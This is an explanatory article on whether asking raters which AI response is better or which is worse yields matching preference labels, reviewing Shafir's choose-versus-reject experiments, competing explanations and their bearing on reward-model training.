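# Choosing versus rejecting in pairwise comparisons of AI responses

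## What would it mean for "better" and "worse" answers to match?

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers of AI assistants collect thousands of these picks, from people and from other language models, and use them to train and rank their systems. Most developers ask for the better response. Some ask for the worse or more harmful one and treat the other as the winner. Doing so assumes that a choose question ("which is better?") and a reject question ("which is worse?") measure the same preference. Since 1993, some psychologists have reported that people's answers to the two questions are not always consistent, and others have disputed this.

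Suppose a user asks how a US presidential election works. Response A explains the Electoral College at length but says there are 270 electors. There are actually 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Response B says only that voters in each state choose electors, who then choose the president. It is correct but dull. A hundred people read both responses and say which is better. Another hundred read them and say only which is worse. If 60 people in the first group pick A as better, one would expect about 40 in the second group to pick A as worse.

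The example adapts a pair of responses from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which used the pair to test models at the AI company Anthropic. In the original, the plain response only admits ignorance and suggests a web search, and the models strongly preferred the detailed response that contained mistakes.

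People can lean the same way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had the language model GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, quality of English and number of factual errors. They then asked 377 crowd workers to pick the better of two answers or call a tie. Long answers with several major factual errors earned a rating of 1025, ahead of short correct answers at 970. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and a gap of that size means winning about 58% of direct comparisons, with a tie counted as half a win. A smaller panel of experts rated the short correct answers higher, 1029 to 892. Wu and Aji asked only which answer was better, so the results don't show how often the same crowd workers would have named the long, wrong answer as the worse one.

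### From picks to scores

A preference label records which response in a pair counts as preferred, and it leaves out most of what the rater thought. Bai and colleagues let their workers say how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated all the others as wins of equal weight. The label also doesn't show whether the chosen response is good. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong.

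Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. The assistant then learns to produce responses that score highly. The usual bridge between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. The probability depends only on the difference between them, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula.

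Real labels often violate the formula's assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one of many texts to spell these out, lists transitive preferences (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), a single number for each response's worth, probabilities that depend only on score differences, and comparisons that do not depend on one another or on the annotator. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that when the assumptions fail, training aims for the scores whose predicted win rates are closest, on average, to the win rates in the data. They describe a typical dataset as a list of triplets, each containing a prompt, the preferred response and the other response. A triplet does not record which question the rater answered, so a reward model will fit a mixture of "better" and "worse" answers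 as readily as it fits either kind alone.

### Turning "worse" into "better"

When a rater who can't abstain calls A the worse of two responses, only B can be the better one, so the developer can store the triplet with B as the winner. (With three responses, a "worst" pick provides less information because it leaves the order of the other two unknown.) In the Bradley-Terry formula, B's chance of winning is always 100% minus A's, so reversing the sign of the score difference turns 73% into 27%. If the same scores underlie both kinds of answer, picking A as "worse" provides the same information as picking B as "better".

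Bai and colleagues needed this kind of flip. Their workers chose the more helpful and honest response on the helpfulness task, but on the harmlessness task, where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one. A reward model meant to favour both helpfulness and harmlessness therefore has to treat the response picked as "more harmful" as the worse one. The base dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

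Decision theorists call this principle procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should reveal the same preference. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explain it by analogy with physical measurement in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. When two objects sit on a pan balance, the side with the heavier one goes down, so the same weighing also shows which one is lighter.

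Preferences are harder to measure consistently than weights. Slovic's *The construction of preference* describes two decades of research in which equivalent ways of asking often produced systematically different answers. Many researchers concluded that people build a preference while they answer, rather than reporting one they already held, as the older theory assumed. Work on language models has mostly proceeded as if this did not matter. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call it "a strong assumption" that the interface either makes no difference or is already good enough to bring out stable preferences.

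Ordinary preference data cannot show whether "better" and "worse" answers match, because annotators are usually asked only which response is better. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public dataset from Nvidia, chose from seven options, none of which used the word "worse": six grades from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and one option for pairs in which neither response was valid.

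### The choose-plus-reject sum

Labels are complementary when the share of raters who pick A as better and the share who pick A as worse add up to 100%. That total is the choose-plus-reject sum. Suppose that in the election example 60 of the 100 choosers pick A as better, and that 55 of the 100 rejecters, instead of the expected 40, pick A as worse:

| Response | Picked as better | Picked as worse | Choose-plus-reject sum |
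|---|---|---|---|
| A (detailed, with an error) | 60% | 55% | 115% |
| B (plain, correct) | 40% | 45% | 85% |

A majority of one group picks A as better, and a majority of the other group picks A as worse. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the "better" answers put A about 0.4 points ahead of B, while the flipped "worse" answers put A 0.2 points behind. Adding each response's share of the "better" answers to its share of the "worse" answers gives two sums, one for A and one for B. These always total 200%, because the shares within each group add up to 100%, so A's sum is as far above 100% as B's is below it.

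There is another way to describe the same result. Let C be the percentage who choose A and R the percentage who reject A. Everyone in the rejecting group who did not reject A rejected B, and so in effect kept A; that is 100 − R percent. Now take the inequality

C + R > 100

and move R to the other side:

C > 100 − R

The upper line means the sum exceeds 100%. The lower line means A does better when raters choose the better answer than when they reject the worse one, here 60% against 45%. In a two-option task with forced answers, the two statements are equivalent, so a study that establishes one also establishes the other.

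The share of people choosing A as better (C) and the share rejecting it as worse (R) can add up to more than 100% without a majority calling A both better and worse. If 80% choose A and 30% reject it, the sum is 110%, but A still wins by a clear majority on both questions. A developer who flipped the "worse" answers would identify the right winner but put the margin at 70% to 30% instead of 80% to 20%. When the sum is above 100%, the question changes which response wins only if C and R both exceed 50%.

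Forced answers matter because ties lower the sum even when the two groups agree. Suppose 20% of each group call a tie. In the group choosing the better answer, 50% pick A and 30% pick B. In the group choosing the worse answer, 30% pick A and 50% pick B. The groups agree perfectly, but A's sum is 80% instead of 100%. Lambert describes public comparison sites that offer a tie button and training interfaces that rule out ties by using an even number of grades. The people in Wu and Aji's study called ties more often than the language models did, so a researcher who compared human and machine sums without setting ties aside could find a difference where none existed.

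### What can break the match

The sum can differ from 100% by chance. With 100 people in each group, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, so 115% suggests a real mismatch but 105% does not. Individual raters are also inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They argue that such content gives people no basis for a preference, and that they supply a number because the task requires one.

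Random error does not necessarily move the sum away from 100%. If every rater tosses a coin, A gets 50% under each question, and the total is still 100%. Mistakes cancel in this way whenever they are equally common under both questions. A sum of 100% therefore shows that the two groups mirror each other on average, but not that any rater had a preference.

Mistakes stop cancelling out when one question is harder than the other. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, but 5% of choosers and 20% of rejecters give the opposite of the answer they mean. Then 77% choose A and 32% reject it, for a sum of 109%, even though people judge the responses by the same standard for both questions. The extra mistakes pull the "worse" answers towards 50%, which raises the sum for the more popular response and lowers it for the other.

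A systematic difference in weighting would persist even if raters never made mistakes. Response A's detail is a conspicuous strength, and its error is a conspicuous weakness. People may give more weight to the detail when looking for the better response and more weight to the error when looking for the worse one. Eldar Shafir proposed this explanation for the experiments he reported in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), and others have since proposed rival explanations. Collecting more labels would measure the two sets of weights more precisely but would not remove the difference between them.

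Some evidence from related tasks suggests that wording can have such effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle earning and losing points. In one experiment they changed only the question, and the answers moved towards the rule that the new wording targeted in some settings but showed no significant effect in others. In marketing research, where people often name both the best and the worst of several products, *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks* reports that the two kinds of answer do not come from the same process, contrary to what widely used models assume. Ghafouri and colleagues collected harm ratings for prompts that meant the same thing in different words, and the same annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale in 16.7% of cases. That figure rests on three pairs of prompts, and some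 of the inconsistency is surely carelessness. But the more consistent annotators also rated content about 13 points more harmful on average, which is hard to explain if errors scatter evenly around a common view. None of these studies compared "better" and "worse" answers for the same pair of AI responses, so they make a weighting difference plausible without measuring it.

Finally, the two questions may be about different attributes, in which case their answers need not match. A step-by-step guide to picking locks can be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. If 90% of one group call it more helpful and 90% of another call it more harmful, the total is 180%, yet every rater may be consistent. Bai and colleagues equate "more helpful and honest" with better and "more harmful" with worse, which makes the pair look like opposites, and they mostly let their workers decide what the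 words meant.

A single word can also hide several attributes. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeating the question will not reveal this, because each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently. Even "better" and "worse" can have this problem. Someone might take "better" to mean more useful and "worse" to mean less accurate, which makes it hard to tell a change of weights from a change of subject. A researcher can partly separate the two by naming the attribute and reversing only the question direction, meaning whether the question asks for more or less of that attribute. Comparing "more harmful" with "less harmful" tests procedure invariance, while comparing "more harmful" with "more helpful" mostly tests whether harm and help are opposites.

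## What did the original experiments find?

Shafir described two options to participants and randomly assigned them to say either which one they would take or which one they would turn down. In each pair, the "enriched" option had marked strengths and weaknesses, while the "impoverished" option was close to neutral on every feature. If answers to the two questions were complementary, the percentage of people choosing an option and the percentage rejecting it would add up to 100%. Across the eight problems in the 1993 paper, the sum for the enriched option ranged from 110% to 125%.

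*Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (Ganzach, 2025) reports that the participants were Princeton students. They worked on paper in a laboratory, and each typically saw two or three of the problems among unrelated questions. Between 139 and 424 people answered each problem. The choosers and the rejecters were different people, so the results show a difference between groups but not how many individuals would have contradicted themselves.

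### The custody problem

One problem asked participants to imagine serving on the jury in a custody case after a messy divorce. The economic, social and emotional facts were ambiguous, so participants had to base their decision on a few observations about each parent. One group read "To which parent would you award sole custody of the child?" The other group read "Which parent would you deny sole custody of the child?"

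| | Parent A (impoverished) | Parent B (enriched) | How pilot participants saw B's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | average | above average | highly positive |
| Bond with the child | reasonable rapport | very close relationship | highly positive |
| Social life | relatively stable | extremely active | close to neutral |
| Work | average working hours | lots of work-related travel | negative |
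| Health | average | minor health problems | negative |

The last column follows Shafir and Cheek (2024), *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*. They add that the pilot participants saw Parent A's features as neutral, so jurors had little reason to award A custody or to deny it. The original rating sheets no longer exist, so nobody can check how far apart the features were.

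Of the people who awarded custody, 64% gave it to Parent B. Of the people who denied it, 55% denied it to Parent B. These shares add up to 119% for Parent B and 81% for Parent A. With 170 participants, Parent B's 19-point excess over 100% is about two and a half standard errors. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than 2% of the time.

In effect, 64% of the jurors who answered the first question gave Parent B the child, compared with 45% of those who answered the second. On the Bradley-Terry scale, B is about 0.6 points ahead of A in the first group and 0.2 points behind in the second.

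### All eight problems

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) tabulated Shafir's results in *Accentuation and compatibility* before rerunning the problems. The percentages below are for the enriched option.

| Problem | Choose / reject question | People | Chose it | Rejected it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | award / deny | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Vacation | prefer / cancel | 172 | 67% | 48% | 115% |
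| College course | take now / leave for later | 424 | 75% | 35% | 110% |
| Lottery, larger prizes | prefer / give up | 279 | 75% | 50% | 125% |
| Lottery, smaller prizes | prefer / give up | 278 | 77% | 40% | 117% |
| Ice cream | choose / give up | 359 | 72% | 45% | 117% |
| Council candidate | vote for / not vote for | 398 | 21% | 92% | 113% |
| Three lotteries | prefer / reject two in turn | 139 | 61% | 56% | 117% |

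The custody problem was the only one of the seven two-option problems in which a majority picked the enriched option both when asked which to choose and when asked which to reject. In the other six, the wording of the question mostly changed the size of the majority. In one of these, the enriched option was a college course with a fascinating reading list and a very good professor but a heavy workload. When students were asked which course to take now, 75% picked it over an average course, and when they were asked which to postpone, 65% postponed the average course.

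The larger-prize lottery has the highest sum, but its result is hard to interpret. *Supplementary Materials for Accentuation and compatibility*, by Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, reproduces the amounts. The impoverished lottery gave a 50% chance of $50, so it was worth $25 on average. The enriched one gave an 80% chance of $150 and a 20% chance of losing $10, so it was worth $118 on average. Three quarters of the choosers took the enriched lottery, yet half of the rejecters gave it up. Perhaps people who were looking for something to reject gave more weight to the possible loss. But a group that misread the question or answered at random would also produce a 50% split.

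The candidate problem is more informative on this point. Candidate B had served honourably as vice president of the town council and raised funds for the local children's hospital, but he had also bragged about his promiscuity and refused to release his tax records. Candidate A was a local businessman who liked camping and had two children at the local school. Most people in both groups decided against B. Only 21% of choosers voted for him, and 92% of rejecters decided not to vote for him. The two figures still add up to more than 100%, because rejecters kept him less often (8%) than choosers picked him.

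Extra mistakes by the rejecters cannot explain that, because they would have pulled B's 92% rejection rate towards 50% and brought its sum below 100%. In the other six two-option problems, the enriched option was more popular overall, so extra mistakes would raise its sum just as a real change in weighting would. The candidate result comes from only one problem, but its 13-point excess is nearly four standard errors.

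Shafir's reject questions also differ from "which is worse?" A student who leaves a demanding course for later may still think it is the better course. The vacation problem offered one spot that was average in every respect and another with sunshine, gorgeous beaches and an ultra-modern hotel but cold water, strong winds and no nightlife. Downs and Shafir (1999), in *Why some are perceived as more confident and more insecure*, report that the choosers stated a preference, while the rejecters imagined holding reservations for both spots and having to cancel one. Giving up something one already has may feel different from passing over something on offer, so the two groups differed in more than whether they were asked to choose or reject.

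### Counting rejections among three lotteries

The eighth problem needs its own calculation because it offered three lotteries: a 50% chance of $50, a 60% chance of $50, and an enriched lottery with an 80% chance of $150 and a 20% chance of losing $20. Choosers picked one lottery, while rejecters gave up two, one at a time. Rejecting one lottery out of three does not show which of the remaining two a person prefers, so what the sum measures depends on which rejections it includes.

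If a lottery counts as rejected when a person gives it up at either step, everyone who does not reject the enriched lottery ends up keeping it. As with two options, the share of people who choose it and the share who reject it then add up to 100% if choosing and rejecting produce mirror-image answers. The rejection rates for all three lotteries add up to 200% because each person rejects two.

If only the first rejection counts, someone who ranks the enriched lottery second adds nothing to its sum, because they neither choose it nor reject it first. If 60% of people rank it first, 25% second and 15% last, and they answer consistently, the sum is 60% + 15% = 75%. With consistent answers, the sum can't exceed 100%, and it reaches 100% only if nobody ranks the enriched lottery second.

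In Shafir's experiment, 61% of choosers picked the enriched lottery and 56% of rejecters rejected it. The other two lotteries together received 39% of the choices and 44% of the rejections. The enriched lottery's two percentages add up to 117%, which is too high for consistent answers under either way of counting. A sum below 100% would be ambiguous, because consistent people could also produce it under the second method.

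### The size of the effect

Chandrashekar and colleagues converted each result into Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size on which 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium. They started from z, the number of standard errors by which a result departs from what complementary answers would give, and from N, the number of people:

r = z / √N

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For the custody problem, z = 2.48 and N = 170 give r = 0.19 and d = 0.39.

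One comparison tested whether the enriched option received more than half of all picks, counting choices and rejections together. Pooled over the eight problems, the effect was d = 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.40), which corresponds to the percentages choosing and rejecting the enriched option adding up to about 116%. The other comparison tested whether more people preferred the enriched option when choosing than when rejecting, and gave d = 0.38 (0.29 to 0.46). Because the two comparisons are equivalent in a two-option task, the second result adds no independent support to the first.

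The pooled effect of 0.38 is probably a little too high. It includes a d of 0.50 for the ice-cream problem, but the percentages in the table imply about 0.36, which would lower the pooled effect to roughly 0.36 as well. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they were calculated as if all 2,219 answers came from different people. Neither correction would bring the original effect near zero.

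### Shafir's explanation

Shafir attributed the pattern to compatibility. People who are choosing look for reasons to take an option, so they give more weight to strengths, while people who are rejecting look for reasons to turn one down, so they give more weight to weaknesses. An enriched option has plenty of both strengths and weaknesses.

A small calculation shows how this could produce the custody result. Suppose a juror sees 10 points of strengths and 10 points of weaknesses in Parent B, and none of either in Parent A. When awarding custody, the juror gives strengths a weight of 0.6 and weaknesses 0.4, so B scores 6 − 4 = 2. When denying custody, the juror swaps the weights, so B scores 4 − 6 = −2. Parent A scores zero both times, so the juror both awards custody to B and denies it to B, even though the juror's view of each feature stays the same.

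The idea came from research on movement. People respond to visual signals faster by pointing than by speaking, and the reverse is true for sounds. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic applied the idea to decisions in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. Chen (2015) describes one of their experiments in *Selection Versus Rejection*. People compared two candidates for an engineering job using their scores for technical knowledge, the more important attribute, and human relations. Among those who simply chose a candidate, 65% favoured the one with more technical knowledge. Another group saw three of the four scores and filled in the missing one to make the candidates equally good. Only 34% of their answers implied a preference for the technically stronger candidate.

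In a later experiment that Chen describes, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky had people predict how students would do in a history course. They saw each student's letter grade from one earlier course and class rank from another. Those who predicted a grade relied more on the earlier grade, and those who predicted a rank relied more on the earlier rank.

In that experiment the favoured information came in the same units as the answer. Strengths and weaknesses share no units with choosing and rejecting, so Shafir was extending the principle by analogy. His percentages also record only what people picked, and he inferred the weights. Downs and Shafir cite more direct evidence from Houston and Weeks, who asked people which features had mattered most to their decision. Choosers named more positive features and rejecters named more negative ones. In 1997, after Ganzach had reported the opposite pattern,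 Douglas Wedell proposed accentuation as a rival to compatibility. This hypothesis holds that all differences weigh more when people choose than when they reject.

### Opposite adjectives for the same two people

Downs and Shafir studied judgments instead of decisions. They showed people a pair of names or descriptions and asked which person an adjective described better. Some participants got one adjective, such as "moral", and others got its opposite. The enriched person in each pair was the one participants knew more about.

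In the opening example, 117 Princeton students read about two small-business owners. Mike gives money to charity and volunteers at weekends, but he also smokes in public and flirts with his employees. Jon plays racquetball, enjoys classical music and hates television. Mike was picked by 52% of the students asked who was more moral and 72% of those asked who was more immoral, a total of 124%.

People showed a similar pattern when they were given only famous names, without descriptions. Downs and Shafir recruited 200 people in Berkeley, California, who knew far more about Ronald Reagan than about John Major, then a recent British prime minister. Shafir and Cheek report that 61% picked Reagan as more confident and 71% picked him as more insecure, for a sum of 132%. Presumably people could recall moments when Reagan seemed confident and moments when he seemed insecure, but few of either for Major.

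Reagan is a striking but atypical case. Across six pairs of celebrities and three pairs of adjectives, the better-known person's sum averaged 108%, and in 4 of the 18 combinations it fell below 100%. Participants left more than a third of the comparisons blank, often because they had not heard of one of the people. In a later study of twelve pairs, all of them new except Reagan and Major, the average was 110%, but Hillary Clinton's sum against Tipper Gore was only 75%. In that pair, 55% thought Clinton was more antisocial and 20% thought she was more sociable.

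That later study also asked its 69 participants to explain their picks. A rater who did not know which adjective each participant had seen judged that 84% of the classifiable reasons fitted that adjective better than its opposite. For example, participants asked who was more insecure mostly wrote about insecurity rather than confidence. Compatibility predicts this, but participants wrote their reasons after each pick and may have been justifying it.

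These experiments are the closest early parallel to asking opposite questions about a pair of AI responses. Participants must name one side of the same pair, and only the adjective in the question changes. The task doesn't involve cancelling a reservation or postponing a course. Mike and Jon also resemble the two election answers, because one has obvious merits and faults and the other has little to praise or criticise.

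The parallel is weaker where the adjectives are not exact opposites. Someone can be confident in public and insecure in private, and 69% of the people Downs and Shafir asked thought that one person could sometimes or often be both more moral and more immoral than another. Some of the excess over 100% may therefore arise because the two adjectives describe different attributes, as "more helpful" and "more harmful" do. Asking who was *less* confident would have avoided this problem, but the experiments always asked which person an adjective described better.

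Downs and Shafir also tested the effect of having the same person answer both questions. Students compared themselves with their resident adviser, an official they hardly knew, on morality and honesty. When separate groups judged the opposite adjectives, the students' sum for themselves averaged 118%. When 82 students answered both questions on a single page, it fell to 105.5%, not significantly different from 100%. People who can see both questions apparently make their answers consistent, so a test that puts "better" and "worse" side by side could miss most of a mismatch between separate groups of raters.

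## Why might choosing and rejecting give different answers?

People may judge the options by different standards when they choose and when they reject. Or they may apply one standard throughout and make more mistakes on one of the questions. A small model helps to keep these possibilities apart. Suppose the enriched option is ahead of the impoverished one by an amount S in its strengths and behind by an amount W in its weaknesses. Then

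log-odds of preferring the enriched option = a × S − b × W

The Bradley-Terry formula measures score differences in log-odds, so a positive value means most people prefer the enriched option. The weights a and b show how much strengths and weaknesses count. In the election example, S is the value of response A's extra detail and W is the severity of its error.

If a and b are the same for both questions, the choose-plus-reject sum is 100%. To let the question matter, keep a and b for choosers and write a′ and b′ for rejecters. The enriched option's sum exceeds 100% whenever its log-odds are higher among choosers than among rejecters. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition

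(a − a′) × S + (b′ − b) × W > 0

### Compatibility

In this model, Shafir's hypothesis in *Choosing versus rejecting* means that a > a′ and b′ > b. Both brackets are then positive, so the sum exceeds 100% for any enriched option, whether or not people like it overall.

Suppose S = 2 and W = 2, and choosers give S a weight of 1.2 and W a weight of 0.8, while rejecters do the reverse. Choosers get 1.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, so 69% of them take the enriched option. Rejecters get 0.8 × 2 − 1.2 × 2 = −0.8, so 31% keep it and 69% reject it. The enriched option therefore wins when people choose and loses when they reject, although only the question has changed. The shares choosing and rejecting it add up to 138%.

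With weights of 1.2 and 0.8, the sum is 138%, more than Shafir ever observed. Much smaller shifts, to weights of 1.09 and 0.91, give 118%, close to his typical result. The effect also depends on how enriched the option is. Halving both S and W at the original weights lowers the sum to 120%.

Chen looked for the shift in attention that compatibility implies. In one experiment, 40 Purdue University students thought aloud while working through 30 two-option problems. Choosers and rejecters mentioned an option's strengths about equally often (16.0 and 15.6 times on average), but rejecters mentioned weaknesses more often (11.8 times against 9.5). This matches half of the predicted pattern, but the students' decisions were still almost perfectly complementary. In another experiment, which tracked the eyes of 48 students, choosers did not look longer at strengths, and rejecters did not look longer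 at weaknesses. People can weigh a feature heavily without looking at it for long, so the eye-tracking result is only mild evidence against compatibility.

### Accentuation

In a 1995 experiment that Chen describes, Yoav Ganzach found the opposite of Shafir's result. Participants saw job candidates in sets of three: one enriched, one impoverished and a filler that was clearly not the answer. They favoured the enriched candidates more when rejecting than when choosing. Ganzach attributed this to commitment, arguing that people look harder for faults when they choose because they have to live with the candidate they accept but not with the one they turn down. In the model this makes b larger than b′, the opposite of what compatibility implies.

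Wedell noticed that the enriched options were mostly the more popular ones in Shafir's problems and the less popular ones in Ganzach's. Accentuation, the idea that differences between options weigh more in choosing than in rejecting, could explain both sets of results. Wedell argued that differences weigh more in choosing because people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, and they justify it by focusing on how the options differ.

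Suppose the enriched option has an overall advantage of 1, and choosers multiply it by 1.5 while rejecters don't. Then 82% choose the option and 27% reject it, for a sum of about 109%. If the option instead has a disadvantage of 1, 18% choose it and 73% reject it, for a sum of about 91%. In each case, most choosers and most rejecters favor the same option, because multiplying an advantage or disadvantage by 1.5 makes it larger but doesn't reverse it.

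The custody problem is only weak evidence against this. One majority awarded custody to Parent B and another denied it to Parent B, but the second majority was only 55% of roughly 85 people, which could occur by chance if people were evenly split.

Wedell tested accentuation on 26 problems. For each problem, he averaged the share of people who chose the enriched option and the share who kept it when asked to reject one. These averages ranged from about 30% to 70%. He compared how steeply each share rose with the average. If the question made no difference, plotting each share against the average would give two lines with a slope of 1. Compatibility predicts parallel lines with the choosers' line higher, while accentuation predicts that the choosers' line is steeper and crosses the other. According to Chen, the slopes were 1.20 for choosers and 0.82 for rejecters, as accentuation predicts.

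### Noisy rejection

The same crossing lines would appear if people answered reject questions less accurately, as Ganzach shows in a short proof. Suppose that 50 + x percent of people truly prefer option A and that choosers report this without error. Among rejecters, random errors move A's support r points closer to 50%.

A is chosen by: 50 + x

A is kept by: 50 + x − r

A is rejected by: 100 − (50 + x − r) = 50 − x + r

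A's sum: (50 + x) + (50 − x + r) = 100 + r

By the same steps, B's sum is 100 − r. Neither option has to be enriched for this to happen.

The size of the true preference, x, cancels out of the sum, but r usually depends on x. If a fraction e of rejecters give the reverse of the answer they mean, r is 2ex. For example, if 70% of people prefer A, x is 20. If one rejecter in ten answers backwards, r is then 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4, and A's sum is 104%. When the options are equally popular, x is zero and the mistakes cancel. The more popular option is still chosen more often and rejected less often as long as fewer than half of the rejecters answer backwards.

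Chen and her adviser, Robert Proctor, proposed in 2017 that understanding a reject question takes some of people's mental effort, leaving less for comparing the options. The experiments in Chen's dissertation show that misunderstanding is common. Of the 20 students who thought aloud while rejecting, 12 treated the first problem as a choose question until Chen corrected them.

Four later online experiments began with a practice question that offered a guaranteed gain of $60 and a guaranteed loss of $60. Across the four, 1.2% of choosers picked the loss, while 12.7% of rejecters rejected the gain. The percentage of choosers who picked the gain and the percentage of rejecters who rejected it therefore add up to 111.5%, although presumably nobody prefers losing $60. Accentuation does not explain so large an excess well. If choosers gave the difference between the options 1.5 times as much weight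 as rejecters did, only about 5% of rejecters should have rejected the gain.

Chen warned everyone who got the practice question wrong, printed the word "reject" in bold red, and halved the number of problems per person. The table shows how the slopes changed. Its last column gives the sum they imply for an enriched option whose average preference is 70%, assuming the two lines cross at 50%.

| Experiment | People recruited | Slope, choosing | Slope, rejecting | Sum at 70% |
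|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students online, plain instructions | 250 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 112% |
| Students thinking aloud | 41 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 101% |
| Crowd workers, clear instructions | 604 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 103% |
| Students online, clear instructions | 601 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 107% |
| Students with eye tracking | 49 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 108% |
| Crowd workers, time limit | 606 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 105% |
| Crowd workers, forced wait | 600 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 104% |

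Among online students, clearer instructions reduced the difference from about 12 points to 7. Misreading the instructions therefore probably caused a good part of the original difference, but some difference remained in every experiment except the one in which participants thought aloud.

Chen, like Wedell, calculated the average preference from the same answers used for the two lines, so a steeper line for choosers automatically means a flatter one for rejecters. To get an independent measure, she asked 300 crowd workers to rate how likely they would be to choose, or to reject, each option on its own. The pattern was similar when she used those ratings instead of the averages.

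The evidence that effort is the cause is weaker. Rejecters took longer than choosers in most of the online experiments (with plain instructions, for example, 27.9 seconds per problem against 25.2). In the eye-tracking experiment, their fixations on the options lasted slightly longer, 217 milliseconds against 211, but they spent no more time looking at the options overall. If rejecters had little mental effort to spare, a time limit should have widened the gap between the slopes. Chen's limit cut the average decision to about 12 seconds, half the time crowd workers had taken without a limit, but the gap did not grow significantly. She had to discard a third of those answers as too fast to be genuine, which makes the comparison less reliable.

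Thinking aloud nearly removed the gap between choosing and rejecting. Chen's corrections may have helped, but she also reminded the eye-tracking participants of their task, and their gap was large. Having to give reasons is therefore the more likely cause. This fits Wedell's explanation, because people who must justify a rejection aloud need to compare the options as closely as people who are choosing. But there were only 20 people per question, so the result needs to be replicated.

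### When both options are bad

In the cases discussed so far, at least one option has usually been tolerable. Raters of AI responses often have to compare two bad ones, and several studies suggest that rejecting is easier than choosing when both options are bad.

Meloy and Russo (2004), in *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject*, measured how certain people were of their final decision, how far their ratings of individual features strayed from the middle of the scale, and how much an early preference influenced their interpretation of later information. Their first study supported the existing view that choosers draw sharper distinctions than rejecters. When both options were uniformly negative, however, rejecters drew the sharper distinctions. Meloy and Russo concluded that decisions go more smoothly when the question matches the options, as when people choose between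 good options or reject one of two bad ones.

The two-weight model can produce this reversal without any new assumption. Under compatibility, weaknesses have a weight of 0.8 for choosers and 1.2 for rejecters. If both options have only weaknesses and A is less bad by 1, 69% choose A and 23% reject it, a sum of 92%. For strengths, the weights are swapped. If both options have only strengths and A is better by 1, 77% choose A and 31% reject it, a sum of 108%. Compatibility therefore produces the same pattern as accentuation when all the features are good, and the opposite pattern when they are all bad.

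In *Rejecting a Bad Option Feels Like Choosing a Good One*, Perfecto, Galak and colleagues (2017) criticised Meloy and Russo's materials for mixing good and bad traits. One supposedly positive employee was "a plodder", and a supposedly negative one had spells of above-average productivity. They also point out that when the options were negative, people were about equally confident whether choosing or rejecting, so the reversal was incomplete for confidence.

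Their own studies used cleaner materials and larger samples. In the largest, 1,501 people who had passed an attention check saw eight pairs of attractive women's faces and eight pairs of unattractive ones. Each person either chose or rejected one face per pair and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Choosers were more confident than rejecters about the attractive pairs (7.04 against 6.33) but less confident about the unattractive pairs (6.05 against 6.45).

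A second study replaced the faces with pairs of words, such as "joy" and "kiss" or "murderer" and "tumor". The crossover was larger among the 287 people analysed. For positive pairs, choosers averaged 6.92 and rejecters 6.04, while for negative pairs, choosers averaged 5.79 and rejecters 7.02. But the share of people preferring each word did not differ between choosers and rejecters.

Perfecto and colleagues attribute the confidence to a feeling of ease, which people mistake for evidence that they have decided well. In a third study, participants rated matched decisions as easier. In a fourth, half of the participants read a warning that the wording could affect how easy the decision seemed, which appeared before each confidence rating. Choosers were 1.4 points more confident than rejecters about positive pairs without the warning, but the difference was less than 0.1 with it. For negative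 pairs, the warning reversed the difference, so it may have led people to overcorrect.

These results don't settle whether matching the question to the options changes what people pick. Perfecto and colleagues paired words and faces that were about equally appealing, so there was little overall difference for either question to magnify. A proper test needs two bad options, one clearly less bad than the other. Even if the picks stayed the same, the change in confidence could matter for preference data. If asking for the better of two bad responses also makes people express weaker preferences, a filter that drops weak preferences, like the one Bai and colleagues used, would remove more of those pairs.

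### Does rejecting make people think harder?

Sokolova and Krishna (2016) concluded in *Take It or Leave It* that rejecting makes people deliberate more. This is nearly the opposite of the noisy rejection explanation, in which the extra effort of rejecting is a handicap. They used decision problems with known biases that careful thought reduces. One was the Asian disease problem, in which people pick either a safe or a risky programme to fight an epidemic. Their answers normally depend on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. When participants rejected a programme instead of choosing one, their preferences were more consistent across the two descriptions.

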